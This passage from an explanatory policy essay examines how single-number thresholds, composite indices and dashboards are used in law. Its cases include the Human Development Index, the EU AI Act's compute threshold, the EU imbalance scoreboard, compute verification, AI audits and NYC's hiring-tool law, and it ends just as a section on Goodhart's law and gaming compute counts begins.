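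Delay is less of a problem for the Extended Benefits trigger than for most uses of social statistics. If benefits start late, unemployed people lose some weeks of income, but the later payments are still useful. Like the 45-million-user threshold, the trigger uses a measurement of the recent past to determine what somebody must do next.

Governments that want to know sooner use leading indicators, statistics that tend to change direction before the economy does, such as building permits and new factory orders. The Conference Board, an American business research group, combines ten of them into one index. The index fell for almost two years from the spring of 2022, and the board predicted a recession that never came.

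In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule for detecting recessions quickly and reliably enough to start automatic payments to households. It signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The committee of academic economists that usually decides when American recessions begin announced in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier, which was too late to trigger such payments. Sahm's rule, which Congress has not adopted, is much faster, but it signaled a recession in the summer of 2024 and none followed.

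The closest legal equivalent to planned compute is in the EU treaties, whose 3% limit applies to a government's "planned or actual" deficit. A finance ministry can therefore tell before the year begins whether its budget will break the limit. Its forecast can still be wrong, because tax receipts and benefit payments depend on the economy, which a ministry controls less completely than a developer controls its chips.

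No one plans the level of human influence over a whole economy, so no one could supply a figure for it in advance, but organizations do plan some of the decisions that change it. An agency that intends to let an AI system decide benefit claims, for example, knows the start date and the approximate number of claims months ahead, and a law could require it to report both before the system starts.

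## One number or a dashboard

A notice of that kind could list several figures, such as the number of claims, the share the AI system decides without a person, and the share of its decisions that people successfully appeal. Lawmakers who wanted a threshold would have to choose one of these figures, combine them, or let an official weigh them.

A single number is the easiest indicator to apply. A clerk can compare an unemployment rate of 5.2% with a trigger of 5% without judging the state of the economy. A single number also fits in a headline and lets journalists rank countries, and ministers notice a bad ranking even when no law refers to it.

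A single number usually hides more when its components have no common unit. Training compute needs no weighting because every operation counts the same, and GDP can add cars to haircuts because both have prices. Health and education have no common unit, so anyone who combines them into one index has to decide how much extra schooling makes up for a shorter life, and readers of the index rarely see that decision.

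### How a composite index works

The best-known composite index is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has used to rank countries since 1990. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq created it with help from Amartya Sen. Sen later recalled thinking that a single index was too crude. Haq wanted one as crude as national income because he thought only another single number could compete with it.

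Statisticians begin by putting every component on the same scale, which they call normalising. UNDP sets a lower and an upper goalpost for each component and calculates how far a country has moved from one to the other:

score = (value − lower goalpost) / (upper goalpost − lower goalpost)

These are the scores of an invented country:

| Component | Value | Goalposts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Life expectancy of 72 years | 20 and 85 years | 0.80 |
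| Education | 13.5 years of schooling expected for children; 9.75 years completed by adults | 0 and 18 years; 0 and 15 years | 0.70, the average of 0.75 and 0.65 |
| Income | $15,000 per person | $100 and $75,000 | 0.76 |

The formula uses the logarithm of income, so a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 adds as much to the score as a rise from $10,000 to $20,000.

The next step is to choose weights. UNDP gives the three components equal weight. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report for the UN secretary-general by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, grants that equal weights are transparent but calls them "essentially arbitrary". It describes alternatives, each with a drawback. Statistical methods can derive weights from patterns in the data, but this hides the value judgments. Experts or the public can set the weights, but the result depends on whom the organisers ask. Researchers can also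 try to infer what people care about, but this is hard to measure.

Goalposts can also act as hidden weights. If a component's lower goalpost is zero and the statisticians double the upper one, every later change in that component moves a simple average half as much as before.

The last step is to combine the scores. Until 2010, UNDP added the three scores and divided by three (the arithmetic mean). It now multiplies them and takes the cube root (the geometric mean). The invented country gets about 0.75 either way, because its three scores are close together.

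The formulas can disagree when the scores are far apart. For example, a country might score 0.6 on each part of an index of health, education and personal safety, then ten years later score 0.9 for health, 0.8 for education and 0.2 for safety.

| Method | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.63 | Better |
| Arithmetic mean, with 40% of the weight on safety | 0.60 | 0.59 | Worse |
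| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.52 | Worse |

With equal weights, the arithmetic mean rises because the gains of 0.3 in health and 0.2 in education together exceed the loss of 0.4 in safety. The geometric mean falls because it depends on proportional changes. Health rose by half and education by a third, which together would have doubled the product of the three scores, but safety fell to a third of its old level, so the product shrank by a third.

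All three calculations are correct. They differ in whether better health and schooling can make up for much more danger, which is a value judgment. If a law required an inquiry whenever this index fell, the choice of formula would determine whether the inquiry took place.

### What the HDI's new formula changed

Under the old formula for the Human Development Index, a country could fully offset poor health with a high income. UNDP adopted the geometric mean in 2010 so that a low score on one component would pull the total down further. The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected that most users would not realise that the new formula also put much less weight on long life in poor countries.

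Under the current goalposts, if a country with an average income of $500 and a life expectancy of 55 lost a year of life expectancy, it would need about $24 more income per person to keep its HDI unchanged. A country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80 would need about $5,600. With an arithmetic mean, the poor country would need about $54, so the geometric mean cuts the implied price of a year of life there by more than half. This is because the country's income score is only 0.24, and a given increase raises a geometric mean most when it is in the lowest score.

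UNDP had kept the index's name and equal weights but changed the trade-offs between its components. Any law that attached a duty to an HDI value would have changed too. A geometric mean can never exceed the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so the new formula could lower a country's score but never raise it. Some countries might have fallen below a legal threshold even though nothing in them had changed.

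### The case for a dashboard

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked Sen and fellow economists Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring economic performance and social progress. Their 2009 report compared a single measure to a car gauge that combined speed with remaining fuel, which would be useless because the driver needs to know each one separately. How well people live now and whether they can keep living that way are also separate questions, and a single total could hide a decline in sustainability.

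The commission did not reject composite indices altogether. It admitted that dashboards lack the appeal of a single headline figure, and it asked statistical offices to publish the data others would need to build their own indices.

The Sustainable Development Goals, which UN member states adopted in 2015, are the largest dashboard in use, with 17 goals, 169 targets and more than 230 indicators. Inter Press Service's *The World Knows What Must Be Done* (2026) reports that fewer than one in five targets are on track worldwide. That finding comes from the Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), a research network set up under the UN. Alongside its *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), SDSN also publishes the SDG Index, a composite score that ranks countries on the goals.

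Missing a target has no fixed consequence. In 2022 Frank Biermann and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 studies of the goals' political effects and found that the goals had mostly changed how people talk about sustainable development and had rarely changed laws or budgets.

The UN's latest attempt is the expert group's report of May 2026. The economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig chaired the group, and Stiglitz was a member. They propose 31 indicators, about half of them from the Sustainable Development Goals:

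| Part of the dashboard | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in armed conflict; greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | Healthy life expectancy; loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | The wealth share of the richest 1% |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people; natural assets |

Two of the 31 indicators measure people's satisfaction with public services and their confidence in the civil service, but none measures whether people can change what their government does.

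Even a group told to keep its list short struggled to do so. According to the United Nations (2026), participants at a meeting in October 2025 stressed the need for 15 to 20 indicators. The final list was at least 50% longer.

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP argues that a dashboard shows which area is doing badly and so where policy should act. It concedes that a dashboard gives no overall assessment. It therefore recommends developing a few headline numbers as well, but its members could not agree on any.

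One option they discussed was household income per person, adjusted for inequality. The details are open, but a simple version would multiply income by one minus the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, and then divide by one minus the Gini index of a typical country. If the typical Gini is 0.36, a country with an income of $20,000 and a Gini of 0.30 would score about $21,900, while a richer but less equal country, with $22,000 and 0.45, would score about $18,900. How strongly the formula should penalise inequality is again a question of values.

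Governments have not settled whether to use one number or several either. A paper that drew on more than 160 submissions went to member states in September 2026. The United Nations reports that some of those consulted want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single composite index. Talks resumed in November with the aim of a General Assembly resolution, which would not bind governments.

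The Club of Rome, an international group that campaigns on limits to growth, had urged the experts to build an overall index despite disputes over the methods. The group's *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition* warns that simple weighted averages can distort rankings and hide weaknesses, and recommends formulas that let a strength in one area only partly offset a weakness in another.

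### Choosing what to cite

Critics of dashboards reply that a long list lets a government pick the results it likes. Suppose a country is doing badly, and each of 31 indicators has only a one-in-four chance of improving in a given year. The government could still expect to announce seven or eight improvements without falsifying anything.

The Welsh official who could relabel his work on growth had this freedom. Governments have it too, because they write their own reports to the UN on the Sustainable Development Goals and decide what to emphasise.

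A composite index limits this freedom because its designers set the weights once and apply them in good and bad years alike. But anyone can publish another index. According to *Building consensus on societal wellbeing* (2025), researchers have proposed several hundred alternatives to GDP, and their variety has helped GDP keep its position. A minister who dislikes one composite can cite another, much as she could cite a different line of a dashboard.

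Some people the UN's experts consulted feared that too much complexity would make everyone fall back on GDP. That seems plausible, since international policy rules already use GDP. UN secretary-general António Guterres called it "our go-to tool for international policy rules" in remarks carried by Daily Tribune's *Bring the GDP Dashboard's indicators to life* (2026).

Shortening a dashboard helps only a little. Specifying in advance which values matter and who has to respond to them would help more, and two EU laws try to do this without reducing everything to one number.

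### The AI Act's number and its annex

The AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations covers the ordinary case. For a model below it, the Commission can turn to Annex XIII, which lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or an indication of it from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
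- the results of capability tests
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

The annex assigns no weights to its criteria and does not state how many a model must meet. The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider can ask for a new assessment once six months have passed.

The two parts make up for each other's weaknesses. The threshold is easy to apply but would miss a small, dangerous model, which the annex could catch. Designating such a model could start the kind of dispute that a count of operations avoids, so officials would probably use the annex rarely.

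There is too little public information to test this. Providers notify the Commission privately, so outsiders can't count how often the presumption has applied, though Epoch AI's count of more than 30 models suggests the scale. No designation under Annex XIII appears to be public. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it does not seem to have done so yet. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models was due to begin only in August 2026, so even a clear breach would have had few consequences before then.

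The Act lets the Commission change the threshold and the annex without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This partly follows the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who recommend that lawmakers provide for replacing a metric as well as updating its value.

### The EU's imbalance scoreboard

The EU has much longer experience with its macroeconomic imbalance procedure, which it adopted in 2011 after the euro area's debt crisis. The older limit on government deficits had missed some of the danger. Spain and Ireland both ran budget surpluses shortly before the 2008 crash, while private borrowing and house prices soared. The new procedure therefore covers the whole economy:

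1. Each autumn the Commission compares 13 indicators for every member state with fixed thresholds. Politis' *Καμπανάκι Κομισιόν για τις εξωτερικές ανισορροπίες της Κύπρου*, a Cypriot news report, gives three of them: a current-account deficit of 4% of GDP, net foreign liabilities of 35% of GDP, and company debt of 85% of GDP.
2. Officials interpret the results and choose some states for an in-depth review. According to the European Commission's *Alert Mechanism Report* web page, they also draw on figures outside the scoreboard.
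3. After the review, the Commission decides whether the state has no imbalances, imbalances or excessive imbalances. As Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis explained in *Remarks by Commissioner Dombrovskis at the press conference*, it considers how serious the problem is, how it is changing and what the government is doing about it.
4. If the imbalances are excessive, the member states' finance ministers can open a formal procedure and demand a plan to correct them. A euro-area state that repeatedly fails to comply can face a yearly fine of 0.1% of its GDP.

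The European Commission's *Alert Mechanism Report 2026* (2025) counts how many states passed each threshold in 2024. Adding up those counts and following the cases through the next stages gives this result:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Values checked (27 states, 13 indicators) | 351 |
| Values past their thresholds | 93 |
| In-depth reviews | 7 |
| States with imbalances | 3 |
| States with excessive imbalances | 1 |
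| Formal procedures opened | Apparently none |

In 2024, 24 of the 27 EU states exceeded the threshold for growth in unit labour costs, which are what employers pay for labour per unit of output. Wages had risen across Europe after the inflation of 2022 and 2023, so exceeding the threshold no longer distinguished one state from another. Greece and Italy were among the three states still within it, but the Commission reviewed both for other reasons.

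The previous year's outcome was a better guide to which states would face a review. The Commission had already found imbalances in all seven states on the list (Greece, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Romania, Slovakia and Sweden). In June 2026 it cleared Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden, and found excessive imbalances only in Romania.

The latest round, published on 24 November 2026, followed the same pattern. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* lists Bulgaria, Hungary, Italy, Romania and Slovakia for review. The last four are the states that still had imbalances in June. Bulgaria is new to the list. A year earlier, the Commission had expressed concern about its house prices, household borrowing and labour costs but had not ordered a review.

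Cyprus is not on the list, although Politis reports that it crossed five of the 13 thresholds in 2025. Its current-account deficit was 8.4% of GDP, the largest in the EU and more than twice the threshold. The Commission noted that special-purpose companies, which multinational groups set up to hold assets or move money, strongly affect Cyprus's net foreign liabilities. This would not have mattered under an automatic rule. But when officials can weigh such details, a government has less reason to worry about crossing a threshold, and others may suspect the officials of leniency.

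Infostart's *Jövőre az Európai Bizottság átfogó vizsgálatba kezd Magyarországon* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same round, notes that passing a threshold does not by itself bring a sanction. The later stages have been nearly as mild. In 2018 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how EU institutions work, criticised the Commission for never having recommended the formal procedure, even for states that had excessive imbalances for years. The Commission still seems never to have recommended it.

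The EU's single-number rule, the 3% deficit limit, has led to formal action much more often. Ten countries are now under an excessive deficit procedure, according to the Brussels Times. In November the Commission said it would recommend a finding that Bulgaria and Hungary had taken no effective action. Officials have some discretion here too, and the Commission concluded it had no grounds at this stage to open a procedure against Germany or Lithuania. Punishment is rare under both systems. Finance ministers set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero in 2016, and it seems no government has ever paid a fine for its deficit.

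The comparison favours the single number, though not conclusively. Governments write their own budgets, while house prices and wages depend on millions of other people. This makes it easier to hold a finance minister responsible for a deficit than for a housing boom. It would probably also be hard to hold one minister responsible for any measure of human influence, since no single minister controls it.

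Several indicators can have firmer consequences if the rule sets how many thresholds must be met. The UN does this for its list of least developed countries, which get tariff-free access to many markets. Every three years a committee checks income per person and two composite indices, one of health and education and one of vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks. A country normally qualifies to leave the list once it meets two of the three thresholds in two consecutive reviews. The UN General Assembly can delay its departure, as it did for Vanuatu after a cyclone in 2015, but eight countries had left by the end of 2024.

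The rule has an exception for countries whose income is far above the usual threshold. Equatorial Guinea left the list under this exception in 2017 because of its oil revenue, without passing the threshold on either of the two composite indices.

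## Who can check the number

Income per person is one of the three tests for leaving the UN's list of least developed countries, and it is calculated largely from the countries' own national accounts. A government that would lose tariff-free access by leaving the list therefore supplies part of the evidence for that decision. An AI developer that reports its compute use to a regulator is in a similar position. There are four ways to get the numbers a rule depends on, and they differ in how much others must trust the party being measured.

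| Arrangement | Access needed | Skill needed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measured party reports, as when a developer notifies the European Commission | Only its own records | Little, for whoever receives the report | None |
| A supplier's records confirm the report, as a cloud company's bills could | The records, through the customer's consent or a legal right | Enough to turn hours of chip use into operations | Weak if the supplier has a stake in its customer |
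| An outside body measures, as METR does | The model itself, sometimes before release | Rare and expensive | Depends on who pays and who controls access |
| A public office collects data under legal powers, as a census bureau does | Compulsory answers, or records the state already holds | A permanent staff of statisticians | Needs legal protection from ministers |

Nearly all the AI rules adopted so far rely on self-reporting by the party being measured. Such reports are much more reliable when somebody else holds a matching record. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that taxpayers misreport only about 1% of wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from. It estimates that they misreport about 55% of income that nobody else reports, such as the income of many small businesses.

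### What a supplier can see of a training run

For compute, the matching record would usually come from a cloud company or data centre operator. It knows how many chips a customer rents, of which type, for how long, and how much power the chips draw. It doesn't normally see the model, the training data or the code.

In the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 90 days, the supplier's records would show 21.6 million chip-hours. If every chip had run at top speed throughout, the total would have been 7.8 × 10^25 operations, so the records alone prove that the run stayed below the American threshold of 10^26. They also make it very likely that the run passed the EU's threshold of 10^25, because the chips would have to average less than 13% of their top speed to stay under it.

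This assumes that the customer spent all 90 days training one model. It might have spent half that time on experiments or on answering users' questions. Suppliers can often tell these uses apart, since training keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate while demand from users rises and falls with the time of day. A customer could also split a training run between two suppliers, and then somebody would have to add up both sets of records.

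Some of the largest developers have no such supplier. Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, and Google also designs its own chips. The electricity company could still confirm how much power a site uses, but not what the computers did with it. An outside supplier may also have a financial interest in the developer. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic while renting computing power to it.

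The US government did try to involve suppliers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could be used maliciously. The department appears never to have finalised it.

### What outsiders can work out

Researchers without access to any records can sometimes check a figure from published details. Meta published unusually full ones for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. It had 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the approximation given earlier yields

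6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta's declared figure was also 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The company reported 30.84 million hours on chips with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At full speed those hours would have produced 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the declared total implies utilisation of about 35%. Meta had reported 38% to 43% for the main run, and a gap of about this size would be expected if some hours went to restarts or other work.

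The two methods agree well, but every number in them came from Meta. Their agreement shows that Meta's account is consistent. Comparing the two results would catch a careless error and make a false figure harder to maintain.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly don't publish parameter or token counts for their strongest models, so Epoch AI has to estimate training compute from hardware, leaks and performance. Even its most confident estimates have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction. If the estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold, to 6 × 10^25. That is precise enough for a regulator deciding which companies to question, but it would be weak evidence in court.

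### Whether any regulator has checked

No regulator appears to have said publicly that it has checked a developer's declared compute. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the Commerce Department. The announcement did not indicate that officials had compared the reports with hardware records. At the time, no publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

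The European Commission is better equipped to check the number. It can demand documents from a provider, request access to a model and impose fines for false answers, though its power to fine is new. Its guidelines of July 2025 let providers choose how to estimate compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 for a model whose true figure was 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. In California there is little to check, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish the figure.

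Heim and Koessler were right in principle to list external verifiability among the strengths of compute, but lawmakers adopted the measure without setting up any routine for verifying it. The possibility of a check may have been enough, since a company that understates the compute used in a training run by a factor of ten risks being exposed by its suppliers, its staff or Epoch AI. Because compute entered law without a working system of verification, its success is poor evidence that an indicator needs one first.

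### Access to the model

Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that outsiders can rerun a capability test. Before a model's release, however, they need the developer's permission. After release, the public version may still refuse requests that an unrestricted version would carry out.

Time horizons are harder to reproduce than most test results. METR keeps most of its tasks private, so almost no one else can reproduce its figures. METR itself has to trust developers on some points, such as Anthropic's assurance that Claude Opus 4.6 was not trained on the public tasks. A government that wanted an independent check would need its own long tasks and skilled people whose work on them it could time. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the few public bodies that could attempt this.

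Developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. They propose that auditors see internal material, including how a company allocates its compute, and they define four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. They recommend it as a baseline for all developers of frontier models.
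- **Level 2** relies less on the company's statements and covers the whole organisation. They recommend it soon for the leading companies.
- **Level 3** takes still less on trust. Auditors can't yet deliver it.
- **Level 4** would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. This isn't yet feasible either.

By this account, even a good audit today can't rule out that the company has misled the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, and they want auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Many of those who wrote the paper work for organisations that would carry out or promote such audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but this makes their low opinion of current practice more believable.

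### What the state laws will verify

Illinois requires large developers to hire outside auditors. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the clause before passing the bill.

California instead relies on disclosures that officials can follow up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, but empowers government bodies to verify their claims. Large developers must state how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. Employees may well be the most likely to expose a false figure, since nobody outside the company routinely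 sees the records.

The Illinois audit will presumably test whether a company did what its published safety framework promised. AEI similarly describes the three states' transparency rules as holding developers to their safety commitments. An auditor could confirm that a company ran a promised test in May and that a named executive approved the result. That would not establish whether the test was good or whether the promised safeguards were strong enough. The FRONTIER Act would also require an outside judgment of adequacy, but only for its top tier.

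Auditors also can't find a developer that has never declared itself. If a company wrongly concluded that its model was below 10^26, it would not hire an auditor under any of these laws, and only an official inquiry, an employee or an outside estimate would reveal the error.

Officials will also need people who understand the subject, and few people do. Of the 13 authors listed in Ziosi, one has since joined Anthropic and another has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. A member of the advisory group now works for OpenAI. These moves spread expertise but make it harder to find an auditor with no ties to the companies.

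### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required AI audits for longer than any other jurisdiction. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants that they use the tools.

The audits report impact ratios. If a tool advances 50% of the applicants in the most successful group and 40% of those in another, the second group's ratio is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a hiring method with a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. The city requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

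In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these disclosures. The students searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might.

| | Employers | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
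| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These numbers could mean that almost all employers were breaking the law or that almost none were. The 18 employers that published an audit could be 5% of those the law covers, if all 391 used covered tools, or 100%, if no other employer did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an investigator can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are violating the law or exempt from it.

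The uncertainty comes from the law's definition, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

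Publishing an audit could also be riskier than withholding it. The city's fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but an unfavourable audit might help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, which would help explain why the published results looked so good.

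The study's sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students submitted no applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The count has grown slowly since then. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public audit reports by early November 2024.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules left open how independent auditors would get access to a tool, what evidence they should collect and how they should interpret it.

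When the law took effect, the city department responsible for enforcing it could not start investigations on its own. It depended on complaints from applicants, who rarely knew that an employer had used a tool. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement. According to his announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing. The department had found one problem among 32 companies it reviewed, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The department has since promised to enforce the law more actively, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) treats the findings as a warning to companies.

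A compute threshold leaves much less room for this, because a company can't exempt a model by describing its decisions differently. People designing a measure of human control over decisions could easily repeat the city's mistake by making the measure depend on how much weight an organisation says it gives to a machine's output.

### The layoff checkbox

New York State asked employers an even simpler question. National Law Review reports that in March 2025 the state's labour department added a checkbox to the advance notice of mass layoffs that large employers must give under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) law. Employers tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses, and must then name the technology.

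No employer ticked the AI box on New York's layoff notices in the first year. The fullest count, in GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*, covers more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026) adds that the employers included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, both of which use AI in their operations. On 3 December, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still put the number of notices citing AI at zero, though apparently for the same first year.

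Employers have been more forthcoming elsewhere. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts and the reasons given for them, attributed 54,694 US cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, about 5% of the total. At that rate, New York's notices would have included roughly 1,300 workers who lost their jobs to AI. Giella reports that the national figure for the same months of 2026 was 142,393, or 21% of all cuts.

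The comparison is rough because Challenger's count covers the whole country, includes planned cuts and relies on what employers choose to announce. A company may want to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient, but not want to tell a labour department that AI is replacing its staff. Neither figure can be checked against a matching record, so it is unclear which is closer to the truth.

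Even a labour department with full access to a company's files might not be able to tell whether AI contributed to job cuts. Suppose a bank introduces a chatbot, loses some customers and closes a call centre. Its managers could honestly disagree about whether the chatbot contributed, because the answer depends on what they would have done without it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, wants clear guidance on what counts. Guidance would make the answers more consistent, but the employer would still judge why it cut the jobs.

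California's version requires more detail. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026) describes SB 951, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and takes effect in 2027. When AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must state the number of jobs lost, the tasks it will automate and the type of technology. A union or an inspector could later compare the listed tasks with what the company's software does. But the employer still decides whether automation was a substantial cause, and therefore whether to disclose anything.

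In 2026 New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, which Hochul had not signed by late August. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), it would make publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees report every year on how AI had affected their workforce, including jobs they had chosen not to refill. Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026) puts the penalty for not reporting at up to $500 a day. The bill would at least make clear who has to report, although the reports would still rely on employers' own estimates.

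Mondaq also mentions a different approach, a public tracker that California has built from unemployment insurance claims. The state already holds these records and doesn't have to ask employers about their motives. Researchers would still have to decide which claims to connect with AI, presumably from the claimants' occupations, but they could publish their method and let others dispute it.

### Why statistical offices are harder to ignore or deceive

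National statistical offices have legal powers that the New York agencies lacked. US law requires businesses to answer the economic census, which the Census Bureau conducts every five years, and British law makes many business surveys compulsory. When Canada's government replaced the compulsory long census form with a voluntary survey in 2011, the response rate fell from about 94% to 69%. A new government restored the compulsory form for 2016, and the rate rose to almost 98%.

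Some important statistics have no such protection. The US unemployment rate comes from a voluntary household survey whose response rate fell from about 90% in the early 2010s to below 70% in 2025.

When the law compels people and companies to answer a statistical office, it usually forbids the office to share their individual answers with other authorities. This makes it less risky to answer honestly, and New York City's employers had no comparable protection. But it also means that while the office can publish the share of companies that use AI to make hiring decisions, it can't tell a regulator which companies they are. Statistical offices are therefore better suited to measuring a whole society than to deciding whether one company has crossed a threshold.

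The office also has to be independent of the government, whose reputation often depends on the figures. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the numbers were rigged. Career staff compile the monthly figures. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

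The bureau kept publishing unwelcome results. On 9 September it estimated that the economy had 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than it had previously reported. The revision came from comparing its survey with the tax records employers file for unemployment insurance. The bureau had published the method and timetable in advance, so a departure from either would have been easy to notice. These safeguards work less well against slower pressure, such as a smaller budget or a loyal new director who changes the methods. The dismissal may also have made some people trust the figures less, even though nobody had altered them.

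This problem would be acute for a measure of people's influence over their government, because the government being measured would also employ the statisticians. The EU has dealt with a similar conflict over deficits, which governments both run and report. After Greece drastically revised its deficit figures in 2009, the EU gave its statistical office, Eurostat, stronger powers to inspect national accounts and the records behind them. In 2015 finance ministers fined Spain €18.9 million after an investigation found that the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts for years.

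## How measures are gamed and how they go out of date

Valencia's missing health bills made Spain's deficit look smaller than it was, and investigators who could see the region's accounts were able to correct the figure. Gaming changes a number without changing what it stands for. A measure can also drift, which means the link between the number and what it stands for weakens even though nobody cheats and every reported value is accurate. This happens to training compute, for example, when a better training method lets a developer build last year's best model with a third of the compute. An audit can catch gaming, but it will not reveal drift because the reported figures are correct.

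### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist advising the Bank of England, stated the law that now has his name. Central banks had noticed that the amount of money in circulation moved in step with other parts of the economy, and they hoped to steer the economy by controlling the amount of money. Goodhart warned that such a regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure".

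The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics a year after Goodhart. He argued that the more heavily decisions depend on an indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was Washington, D.C., where President Richard Nixon had promised to reduce crime. A theft counted as serious only if the goods were worth at least $50, and police began to value more stolen goods at just under $50. Campbell also worried that teachers who teach only what is on the test leave their pupils worse educated, even if nobody falsifies a mark.

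In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four variants.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score partly means choosing good luck | The model that tops one benchmark usually does a little worse on a fresh one |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary values fails at extreme ones | More fertiliser means more wheat, until there is enough to kill the crop |
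| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other | Children with many books at home do better at school, but their marks stay the same when a government posts books to every family |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims manipulates the measure | A police officer values a stolen bicycle at $49 |

Only the adversarial variant describes gaming. Compute largely avoids the causal problem, because using more of it does make a model better. Drift doesn't fit neatly into any of the variants, because they all describe what happens when somebody uses a measure to choose or control something. Researchers would have looked for cheaper ways to train models even if no law had mentioned compute.

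### Whether developers can game a compute count

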